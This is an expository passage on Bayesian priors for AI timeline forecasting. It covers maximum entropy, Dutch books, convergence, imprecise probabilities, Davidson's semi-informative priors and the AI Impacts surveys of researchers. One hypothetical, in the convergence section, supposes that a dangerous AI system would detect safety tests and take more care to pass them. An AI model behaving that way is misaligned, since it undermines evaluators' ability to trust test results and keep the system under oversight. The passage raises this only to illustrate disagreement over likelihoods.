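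If we know only the list of possibilities, equal probabilities give the highest entropy. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* reports that Jaynes considered this the least prejudiced choice in total ignorance. So without further information, his method reduces to the principle of indifference, and the answer still depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities.

Jaynes recognized a version of this problem himself. When the unknown can take any value in a continuous range, the entropy depends on a background measure, which is roughly a decision about which intervals count as equally large. With no other information, the prior equals that measure. Jaynes admitted that the difficulty was "just the ancient one which has always plagued Bayesian statistics".

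He answered it by asking when two problems are the same, rather than which events are equally likely. Suppose two people want to estimate the rate of some process, know nothing about its time scale, and have watches that run at different speeds. They have the same information, so each must use the same formula for the prior on the rate they measure. Only a prior proportional to 1/rate meets this requirement. This prior gave a 30% chance of arrival within 20 years in the earlier timeline example. The argument is good for people who know nothing about the time scale, but the forecaster in that example had already set limits on the wait.

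To find a prior for an unknown chance of success p, Jaynes imagined a large population whose members have read conflicting newspapers and hold every sort of opinion about p. Everyone then receives the same new evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Jaynes defined complete ignorance as the state in which the spread of opinions is the same afterwards, because the population as a whole has learned nothing. The only prior that meets this definition is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is concentrated near 0 and 1.

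He thought this matched how scientists reason. If one small sample from a jar of an unlabelled compound dissolves in water, a chemist concludes at once that the rest will dissolve too, whereas the uniform prior gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will. Jaynes read the uniform prior as the opinion of someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and so knows that both can happen.

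Jeffreys, however, had dismissed the prior 1/(p(1 − p)) as too extreme, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), which also finds that he gave little justification for preferring his own prior to the uniform one. So even for the simplest problem, an unknown chance, there are at least three candidates for an objective prior. After one success in one trial, the uniform prior gives 67% for the next trial, Jeffreys's gives 75%, and Jaynes's puts practically all the weight on a chance of 100%. Jaynes would say that they suit different states of information. That may be true, but then forecasters have to know which state they are in, and they can't work that out from having no idea what the chance is.

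A practical obstacle is that the method accepts only what Jaynes called *testable* information, meaning a statement that any proposed prior is definitely either consistent or inconsistent with. "The average was 2.5" is testable. His example of information that isn't testable is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. This might be relevant if we respect Jones's judgement, but Jaynes had no way to turn it into a prior. Much of the evidence about AI risk is of this kind. A respected researcher's alarm may well be relevant to the probability of a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify an average or exclude a range.

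Jaynes did have an impressive example of a failed prediction revealing what a calculation had left out. Around 1900 the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs used what amounts to maximum entropy to predict the properties of matter, and the predicted heat capacities were wrong. The failure showed that something was missing from the calculation, and physicists later found that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful where its predictions fail. A forecaster who leaves something out of a prior for human extinction will get no such correction, because the forecast can't be tested.

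### Coherence

Jaynes objected to Savage's view that two people with the same information could hold different priors. He wrote that Savage's personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology" and had no place in applied statistics. Ramsey had already addressed part of this charge in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. There he stopped treating subjective probability as psychology and treated it instead as a condition of consistency on people who act to maximize expected value.

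The standard way to show what consistency requires is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Anna gives a 60% probability to machines matching people at every task by 2050, and also 60% to their not doing so. She therefore considers $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if they do, and for one that pays $100 if they don't. A bookmaker sells her both for $120. Exactly one will pay $100, so she loses $20 either way. If she had given 40% to each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $80, and she would have had to pay out $100.

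De Finetti showed that if someone's probabilities break the probability axioms, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. The converse also holds, so obeying the axioms protects a person from any Dutch book.

The bookmaker only makes Anna's mistake visible. She has made it even if she refuses to bet, or if a bet would make no sense because nobody could collect, as with human extinction. Her two tickets together are a promise of $100, but she values that promise at $120 when somebody describes it as two separate tickets.

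In his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage dropped the bookmaker and began with conditions on a person's preferences between uncertain options. One of them, the *sure-thing principle*, is roughly that if two options have the same result when some event happens, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if they assigned one probability to each event and a value to each result, and preferred the option with the highest expected value.

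Lindley thought that Ramsey and Jeffreys had left no logical alternative to being Bayesian, although he considered Jeffreys's proof faulty even by the standards of 1939. Ramsey had reached the same conclusion earlier and more rigorously. When Lindley told Jeffreys this in the 1950s, Jeffreys was astonished, because he had known Ramsey well enough to be at his deathbed but had never learned of the work.

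So coherence is a good answer to anyone who claims that degrees of belief can't have rules, but it doesn't explain why a belief should be 10%. Anna can make her probabilities coherent by changing them to 60% and 40%, 40% and 60%, or 1% and 99%, and the Dutch book argument doesn't rule out any of these.

Coherence is more useful when a forecaster answers several related questions. Suppose Ben gives a 50% chance that somebody builds AGI this century, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 3% chance of a catastrophe from AGI overall. His first two answers imply 10%, so he has to change something. This check needs no outcomes or other data, so it is one of the few available for an untestable forecast, but it doesn't show which of the three figures he should change.

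### Convergence of opinion

Savage could accept that people start from different priors because he expected evidence to bring them together. But shared evidence can also move people further apart in percentage points. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis prior odds of 1 to 1,000, about 0.1%, and another gives it odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. They see the same evidence and agree that it is 100 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The first person's odds become 100 to 1,000, a probability of about 9%, and the second person's become 100 to 1, about 99%. The gap between them has grown from about 50 percentage points to about 90.

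The gap closes with more evidence. If the likelihood ratio reaches 100,000, the sceptic's odds are 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%, and the other person is above 99.99%. Savage proved a general result of this kind for repeated independent observations. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extended the idea to evidence that need not be independent. If two people agree about which events have zero probability, each can be certain in advance that their forecasts of what comes next will converge as they watch the same sequence.

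The condition about zero matters because someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 will stay there whatever happens, since multiplying odds of 0 by anything gives 0. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the people who do converge will take. Savage acknowledged this in a message he dictated to a colleague in October 1957, which Stigler (2024) transcribes in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*. He said that how quickly data outweigh a prior depends considerably on the prior. He was firmly convinced that extrasensory perception doesn't exist, so it would take "tremendous amounts of data" to change his mind.

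In an early draft of his book, Savage credited Fisher with the argument that, since priors have little effect in large samples, it should be possible to analyse the data without one. He then couldn't find the passage. When he wrote to ask, Fisher replied that the idea was ridiculous and that he could never have said it. The statistician Robert Schlaifer eventually found the passage in Fisher's 1934 paper on likelihood.

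Suppose each new piece of evidence is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 4, as the software project did in the earlier example. The person who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs nine such pieces to reach 99%, and someone who starts at 1 to 1,000,000,000 needs 19. So even extreme sceptics are persuaded fairly soon if the evidence keeps arriving and everybody interprets it the same way.

People may interpret the same evidence about AI differently. Suppose a powerful system passes every safety test its developer sets. Clara thinks this result is four times as probable if the system is safe. David thinks a dangerous system would detect the tests and take more care to pass them, so he considers the result four times as probable if the system is dangerous. Both start at 50% for "safe". Clara moves to 80% and David to 20%, and more results of the same kind would drive them further apart.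 Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagreed about the likelihoods, which the simple convergence results assume people share.

Convergence is also weakest when data are scarce, which is when people need it most. Lindley agreed that scientists reach what he called "apparent objectivity" only once evidence accumulates, and he cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's point that statistical methods are most valuable when there is only a modest amount of data. With no data, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the two people in the first example stay at 0.1% and 50%. A forecaster can still ask what future evidence would bring them together, which may be a better use of their time than arguing about their current probabilities.

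### Refusing to give a single number

A probability of 50% can rest on much evidence or none. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn whose mixture is unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half for both, but the argument for it has more weight in the first case. Keynes also thought that many probabilities have no numerical value.

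In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used this distinction to attack subjective probability, in an argument he called the *paradox of ideal evidence*. Before tossing a penny, we give heads a probability of 1/2. We then toss it a million times, get almost exactly half a million heads, and still give heads 1/2 on the next toss. Popper argued that if a probability measures rational belief, then a million observations seem irrelevant to what we believe.

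According to Stigler's account of the exchange, Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox and pointed to the next *two* tosses. After the million tosses, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 and of three in a row 1/8. A person who knows nothing about the penny should give higher figures, because a first head would be some evidence that the penny favours heads. With a uniform prior on the chance of heads, the figures are 1/3 and 1/4. Popper answered the letter without addressing this point and reprinted his paper the next year essentially unchanged.

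Stigler sides with Savage and thinks Popper looked only at the prior's average. The uniform prior has an average of 50% but extends from 0 to 100%. After a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the average is still 50%, but nearly all of the distribution lies within a tenth of a percentage point of it.

This answers Popper completely for a penny, but an event that can happen only once is harder. Stigler also notes that the probability of a single toss depends only on the prior's average, so a coin known to be fair and a coin about which we know nothing both get 50%. A published figure of 50% for AGI by 2050 likewise doesn't show how much knowledge is behind it, and AGI will not arrive a second time to reveal the difference. A forecaster can, however, say how far particular news would move the figure. With a uniform prior, one head raises the probability of another from 50%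 to 67%, but after a million tosses, one more head changes it very little. A forecast that would jump from 50% to 80% after one surprising result rests on less knowledge than one that would move to 52%.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people reasonably care about this difference when they choose. One of his urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

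No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that fewer than 30 balls are black. Preferring "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, implies that "red or yellow" covers fewer than 60, so fewer than 30 are yellow and more than 30 are black. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Yellow loses under both options in the first pair and wins under both in the second, so it shouldn't affect either choice. A defender of Savage can call this a mistake that people ought to correct once they see it, like a slip in arithmetic. Ellsberg reported that some people who knew the principle stuck to their choices anyway, because they were avoiding bets whose chances they didn't know.

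Peter Walley gave this attitude a full mathematical theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). De Finetti had asked for a single price for each bet, but Walley allowed one price for buying it and another for selling it. Someone who would pay at most $10 for a ticket worth $100 if machines match people by 2050, and would sell one for no less than $80, has a *lower probability* of 10% and an *upper probability* of 80%. To be consistent, their range for the opposite outcome must be 20% to 90%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them, because they would buy a pair of tickets, one on each outcome, for at most $30 and sell the pair for at least $170, and it is always worth $100.

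Probability ranges are the best reply to Fisher's complaint about turning ignorance into knowledge. A person who knows nothing can give a range from 0 to 100%. That range doesn't change if we measure the unknown by θ instead of p, or if we divide one of the possibilities in two.

A forecaster who starts with the full range of 0 to 100% can't learn from evidence, because the range includes priors as close to 0 or 1 as you like. Multiplying all their odds by 100 still leaves some odds as close to zero as you like and others as large as you like, so the range remains 0 to 100%. To learn anything, the forecaster has to choose narrower limits. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes a range of 1% to 50% to about 4% to 80%. But then the forecaster has to defend two numbers instead of one, and somebody can ask why the lower limit is 1% and not 0.01%.

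Ranges can also get wider when information arrives, an effect known as *dilation*. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10% to 80% that machines will match people by 2050. A ticket pays $100 if a fair coin, unrelated to AI, lands heads and machines do match people by then, or if it lands tails and they don't. Before the toss, the ticket has a probability of exactly 50% of paying, because half of p plus half of (1 − p) is one half for any probability p that machines match people. If the coin lands heads, the ticket pays only if machines match people, so its probability is now anywhere from 10% to 80%. If the coin lands tails, the range is 20% to 90%.

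So the forecaster knows before the toss that either result will make the 50% vague. If they never pay more than their lower probability justifies, they would buy the ticket for $30 before the toss and refuse it at that price afterwards. They may even prefer not to see the coin. For someone with a single probability, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Walley's supporters can reply that the coin had only cancelled out the uncertainty about AI, which ought to reappear once the coin has landed. That seems to describe correctly what the forecaster knows, but the forecaster still behaves oddly.

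Using a range of probabilities makes decisions harder even when no new information arrives. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described a pair of bets like the following. The first loses $10 if machines match people by 2050 and wins $15 if they don't. The second wins $15 if they do and loses $10 if they don't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, and anyone with a single probability would expect to gain from at least one of them. With a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of the first bet runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of the second from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. A cautious person who considers each bet separately may turn down both and miss the certain $5. If they know that both bets are coming, they can consider them together and accept, but people seldom know in advance what decisions they will face. Someone who uses a range therefore needs a further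 rule for making decisions, and the theory of ranges doesn't determine which rule to use.

| Defence | What it gives a forecaster who has no data | What the forecaster still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's rule | 50% for a one-off event, treated as a single trial with an unknown chance | The list of outcomes, and an imagined experiment |
| Maximum entropy | Equal probabilities for every possibility on the list | The list, or a background measure if the unknown is continuous |
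| Coherence | A way to catch contradictions among the forecaster's own answers | The probabilities themselves |
| Convergence | No change: people at 0.1% and 50% stay there | Future evidence that both sides would read in the same way |
| A range of probabilities | A statement of ignorance that survives a change of scale, at worst 0 to 100% | Limits narrow enough to allow learning, and a rule for making decisions |

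## Building a prior from thin evidence

A forecaster who can't derive a defensible probability from ignorance alone can still look for comparable cases. Scientists have reached other ambitious goals, and we know roughly how long some of those took. The forecaster can also use the history of AI research itself. By most accounts the field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its researchers have pursued human-level AI ever since without reaching it.

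Davidson (2021) turned these facts into a probability in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and hears only two things each year: how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. If no system has met that definition by 2026, this person has to estimate the chance of success in the next ten years after 70 years without it.

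### Reference classes for human-level AI

Forecasters usually start by finding a reference class and checking how often its members succeeded. The *reference-class problem* is that any event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the rules of probability don't determine which class to use.

AGI, for example, belongs to the class of technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson listed 11 past successes of this kind, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and he allowed for this in his conservative estimate, a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort. His optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within the first 50 years.

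AGI would also transform work and society. Davidson assumed that there have been two such developments in history, and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind, so he concluded that its chance in the first year of research was below 1 in 130.

Davidson also considered famous mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts had found that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of settling a given open one in the next year. This class has the best data, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He thought the most relevant class was technologies that a field is trying to build, although its boundaries are vague.

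Fisher's condition about recognizable subsets would move a forecaster towards narrower classes, which have fewer members. The narrowest class for AGI contains only AGI and has no past members.

Davidson's reviewers suggested more classes. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Another was the time between first imagining a technology and building a working version, which was about a century for computers (Charles Babbage to Alan Turing) but more than two thousand years for flight (the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). A forecaster who already wants a high or low number can probably find a class to justify it.

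Davidson used several reference classes, took a rough figure from each, and weighted them by how relevant they seemed. He called all his arguments fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. The weights are still his judgement, but a critic can see them and substitute others.

### The rule of succession

The forecaster must next combine a starting figure with 70 years of failure. The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession. We can derive it from Bayes's table by counting gaps, much as Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* does.

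Suppose that n balls follow the marked one, and s of them stop to its left. The n + 1 balls on the table leave n + 2 gaps, including the two ends. Every left-to-right ordering of the balls is equally likely, so the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of these gaps. Of the gaps, s + 1 are to the left of the marked ball. The chance that the next throw succeeds is therefore

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

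Averaging over a uniform prior on the chance of success, p, gives the same result:

∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The formula works as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the trials began. Forecasters call these *virtual* observations.

If each year of AI research is a trial, then n is 70 and s is 0, so the chance of success next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all ten of the next years fail is

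71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

which leaves 10/81, or 12.3%, for at least one success.

A year is an arbitrary unit, so it is worth trying others. Counting in months gives 840 failures and 120 further trials, and the answer is 120/961, or 12.5%. Counting in decades gives 1/9, or 11.1%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove the unit altogether. Their formula for the chance of at least one success in the next t years, after T years with none, is

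1 − 1 / (1 + t/T)

which is 12.5% for T = 70 and t = 10. They wanted such a formula because the unit matters a great deal when the record is short. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten if we treat the decade as a single trial, and 48% if we treat it as ten trials. After 70 years of AI research, the record is long enough that years and months agree.

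The choice of prior still matters. Jeffreys's prior, which acts like half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, gives about 6.4%, roughly half of Laplace's figure.

Both priors also imply, absurdly, that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. For the first ten years, the chance was 91% under the uniform prior and 82% under Jeffreys's. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, although most buildings last far longer. Seventy years of failure have corrected much of the early optimism, but he argues that some remains in the final figure.

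The uniform prior also implies that AGI will certainly arrive eventually, because the probability that every trial fails shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses the same oddity for endless success. However many black ravens we have seen, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the claim that every future raven will be black.

### Davidson's four choices

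Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the inputs. In his version, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets the weight of the prior. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting trials and what qualifies as one.

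The first-trial probability comes from the reference classes. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 implies a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which matches Davidson's conservative estimate. He preferred a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. In the 70-year example, 1 in 300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

| Prior | Success in the first year | Success in the first ten years | Success in the next ten years, after 70 years of failure |
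|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, counted in years | 50% | 91% | 12.3% |
| Uniform, counted in months | 92% | 99% | 12.5% |
| Jeffreys's, counted in years | 50% | 82% | 6.4% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 300, one virtual success | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

A low first-trial probability also means that the 70 failures lower the forecast less. They cut the chance of success in a single year from 1/2 to 1/72 under the uniform prior, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 under Davidson's. Researchers' 70 years of failure are therefore a weak argument that AGI must be far off. A very low forecast has to come mostly from the belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

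The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and a century of research fails. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 200. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, and with 0.1, to 1 in 1,100. Davidson found the last two changes unreasonable and preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

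The start date matters less than one might expect. Davidson considered 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 12% if he started counting in 2000, 8.9% from 1956 and 3.3% from 1650. He also tried 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work. That gave only 0.2%, because it counted a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the result was 4% to 5%.

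His choice of trial made a larger difference. A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research labour ever put into the field. He assumed that this total was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. On that assumption, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. In the 70-year example, the chance rises from 2.6% to about 5%. He made a similar calculation for the computing power used to train the largest AI system, which was growing even faster.

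In 2021, his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting by calendar years, 8% by research labour and 15% by computing power. He combined these rules, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and shifted weight away from any rule that had expected AGI by 2020. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The uniform prior would have given 20% by 2036.

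### Are years like trials?

Research accumulates, so it fits a model of repeated trials less well than coin tosses or dice rolls do. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's method, denied that a "first trial" is clearly defined, let alone that its probability tells us about later trials, and called the resulting prior useless.

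Davidson accepted that the model is unrealistic and tested how much this mattered. He supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements, and kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring several achievements made success in the early years less likely, which left more of the 25% for later. He also simulated a process in which researchers must complete steps in order. After about 50 years, its estimate of the chance of success in the next year was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

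These results depend on not knowing how many steps remain. If we know that three independent achievements are still missing, and give each a uniform prior, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%. But the achievements may well not be independent, since one new method could supply several at once. The trials are a fiction, but that doesn't make the model useless. The shape of the curve affects the answer less than the first-trial probability does, and a forecaster using any other model would also have to choose something like that probability.

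A commenter on the *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a more useful test, which is whether the same prior works for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had already run a similar check. He supposed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than 0.5 successes among them in ten years. If each had a 70-year record like AI's, the uniform prior would fail this test by predicting 1.2 successes in the next decade, while a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 would predict about 0.3.

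Another comment on the same announcement argues for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks about them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. At Davidson's 11% growth rate, one doubling takes less than seven years. The argument depends on the contested assumption that we are a random draw from everyone who will ever ask. Someone who argued this way in 1980 would have been wrong, although a defender can reply that most people who ever use the argument will be right.

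### Updating on recent trends

Davidson's imaginary recluse never hears what any AI system can do. Davidson set it up this way to get a starting point that didn't depend on disputed judgements about how close researchers were. But it means a prior based on calendar years can only fall while AGI fails to arrive. Davidson calculated that if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. Sarma and colleagues report that over roughly the same period, expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates.

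Those forecasters were responding to evidence that the prior excludes. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. They also recommend tracking the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Neither trend alone gives a date for AGI, because someone still has to say how much computing power AGI needs, or how long a task has to be before an agent that completes it can also do everything else.

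A forecaster can use the trends as evidence in Bayes' rule. Suppose both kept growing rapidly through 2025 and 2026. "Not by 2036" covers very different futures, so it helps to divide it. This table uses the prior that gave 2.6%, and the likelihoods are invented.

| When AGI arrives | Prior | Chance of seeing such trends by now | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 80% | 22% |
| 2037 to 2066 | 7.1% | 40% | 30% |
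| Later or never | 90.2% | 5% | 48% |

Each posterior is the prior multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the sum of the three products. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 2.6% to 22%, mainly because the bottom row gives only a 5% chance of growth this fast if AGI is more than 40 years away. A sceptic who thinks AI could easily improve quickly for a few years and then stall might put that chance at 20%, which would lower the posterior for 2036 to 9%. Arguments about recent trends are largely about this likelihood, so a forecaster should state it.

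### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster can let one fact raise a forecast three times. Suppose they choose a high first-trial probability because computing power is growing fast. They then define trials by computing power, so the same growth raises the forecast again. Finally, they update on the growth as if it were new evidence.

Davidson advised people to put more weight on calendar years if they had already allowed for fast-growing inputs when choosing the first-trial probability. He also warned against lowering a rule's initial weight for predicting AGI too early, since updating on the failures already penalises the rule for that.

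Related pieces of evidence cause the same problem. AI agents may complete longer tasks partly because developers trained them with more computing power, so the two trends are not independent. Experts have seen both trends too, so a forecaster who updates on the trends and then on the experts' earlier dates partly counts the trends twice. The resulting error can be large. If some evidence is ten times as probable when AGI arrives by 2036 as when it doesn't, counting it once raises a prior of 2.6% to 21%, while counting it twice raises it to 73%.

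A forecaster can avoid counting the same evidence twice by writing down which facts went into the prior before looking at the rest. For each later piece of evidence, the forecaster asks how surprising it is to someone who already knows everything on the list. If the list includes how fast computing power grew, AI systems' ability to complete longer tasks may not be very surprising, so its likelihood ratio should be closer to 1.

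Someone building a prior in 2026 can't really forget the last few years, and may choose 1 in 50 over 1 in 300 because of them. Davidson's thought experiment about isolation helps a little. It also helps to use a reference class that somebody else compiled for another purpose. AI Impacts did this with the conjectures, which it had not selected for difficulty.

### A sensitivity check

Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analyses of the models that shape expectations about AI. Such analysis is even more important for a prior, because there are so few data to correct it. The forecaster varies one choice at a time across the range a reasonable critic might defend, and publishes every result. The results for the 70-year example are below.

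| Choice | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1 in 300, one virtual success, calendar years from 1956 | 2.6% |
| Count in months, with the first-trial probability converted to match | 2.6% |
| Start counting in 2000 | 3.0% |
| Use half a virtual success, or ten | 2.2%, or 3.2% |
| Start with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible | 2.0% |
| Count growth in research labour, at 11% a year | 5.0% |
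| First-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100 | 0.9%, or 5.6% |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 3,000, or 1 in 50 | 0.3%, or 7.8% |

An arbitrary choice, such as the unit of time, should barely change the answer. This prior passes that part of the check, but only because we converted the first-trial probability to match the unit. Applying 1 in 300 to each month would give 9.5%.

Choices that express a real opinion may change the answer, and the published range has to include the resulting forecasts. Here, varying the first-trial probability alone moves the forecast from 0.3% to 7.8%, so publishing only "2.6%" would not meet that requirement. The forecaster should also report what the prior implies about the past and about other technologies. This kind of check revealed the uniform prior's 91% probability for the first decade.

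Finally, the forecaster should update both ends of the range on the later evidence. If the evidence is ten times as probable when AGI arrives by 2036 as when it doesn't, 0.3% becomes about 3% and 7.8% becomes about 46%. If a decision would be the same at both figures, the choice of prior doesn't affect it. Otherwise, the forecaster should focus on the reference classes, because the first-trial probability comes from them.

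## Wording a timeline question: surveys of AI researchers

A forecaster who has built a prior for AI timelines will usually want to compare it with expert opinion. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will outperform people at everything. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do so at every task by 2047. AI Impacts asked other researchers in the same survey about every occupation instead, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions sound almost identical, so anyone who quotes one of these dates needs to know which question the researchers were answering.

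### How the surveys work

AI Impacts tries to survey everyone who published at leading AI venues in the previous year and whose address it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 738 people answered in 2022, when the survey covered two conferences, and 2,778 in 2023, when it covered six venues. Researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

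Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites to take its surveys don't respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that 15% responded in 2023, when AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% for the 2024 survey. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who respond think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk have no special reason to take part.

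Some bias remains. In the 2023 survey, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner, so a full response might have given slightly earlier dates. The method also misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

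AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent a subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about every task and 774 answered the question about every occupation. Random assignment makes such groups alike on average, so a large difference between their answers comes from the questions rather than the respondents.

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts then fits a *gamma curve* to these answers, a standard model for waiting times whose shape and spread depend on two numbers. If a respondent gives a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 58, a gamma curve fits almost exactly and gives a probability for every other date, such as 38% within 20 years. AI Impacts averages all respondents' probabilities for each year, and the headline date is when this average reaches 50%. Another type of curve, or a median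 instead of an average, could give a different date.

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so, like Laplace's rule of succession, it can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone will never arrive.

### Every task and every occupation

By AI Impacts' definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when the same is true of every occupation. For both definitions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the machines.

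AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and released the results more than 18 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for the 2024 survey come from Portfolio, and those for earlier surveys come from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
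| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates are in the wrong order, because HLMI implies FAOL. A nurse's work consists of tasks, such as giving injections, noticing that a patient is getting worse and deciding whom to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and also the task of fitting them together. The same goes for every other occupation. FAOL need not imply HLMI, because there are tasks that nobody does for a living. Anyone who understands the definitions this way and gives coherent probabilities must therefore consider FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and give it a 50% date that is no later.

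The exact wording makes the gap even odder. FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do each occupation, which is slightly easier to satisfy than HLMI's requirement that machines can do every task. The FAOL definition even calls an occupation a "task".

The combined dates for single occupations have the same problem. In 2023 the researchers predicted that HLMI would come before the automation of their own job. If both dates were right, there would be some years in which machines could do every task in AI research better and more cheaply than people but still couldn't replace AI researchers.

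The forecast date for HLMI was also earlier than the date for one of the survey's 39 specific tasks, solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The two forecasts may be consistent, because HLMI requires machines to beat human workers, and human mathematicians may also be unable to solve the problem.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. Several causes are possible, and we can roughly test some of them with the survey's numbers.

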